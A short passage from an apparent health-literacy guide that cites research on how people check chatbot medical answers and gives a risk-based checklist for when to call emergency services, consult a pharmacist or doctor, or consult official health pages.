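Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mainly on the person. Some checked regardless of the question, while others trusted the chatbot by default. It would be better to base the decision on what could happen if the answer is wrong. Peng and Feng also propose matching safeguards to risk, but nobody has tested their framework yet. The checklist below is also based on judgement.

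In a possible emergency, the user should get help without checking the chatbot's answer first, because even a minute in PubMed delays care. If the chatbot advises urgent care, she should not spend an hour trying to prove it wrong. If it advises waiting but she has one of the symptoms in the first row, she should ignore that advice.

| If the answer is wrong | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
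| Someone could die or suffer lasting harm within hours | Chest pain, trouble breathing, a drooping face, weakness on one side, slurred speech, a sudden severe headache, heavy bleeding, a severe allergic reaction, a possible overdose, an immediate risk of suicide | Call the emergency number now, without checking anything first |
| It could cause serious harm | Starting, stopping or combining medicines, a dose for a child, pregnancy, a worrying test result, a long-term illness that is getting worse | Ask a pharmacist or doctor before acting, and bring the chatbot's answer and any source that disagrees with it |
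| It could waste money or prolong a minor problem | A cold remedy or jet lag in a healthy adult | Read the label or a national health service's page, and see a professional if the problem gets worse or doesn't go away |
| Nobody will act on it | The meaning of a medical term, how a vaccine works | Treat it as provisional, and open a source before passing it on |
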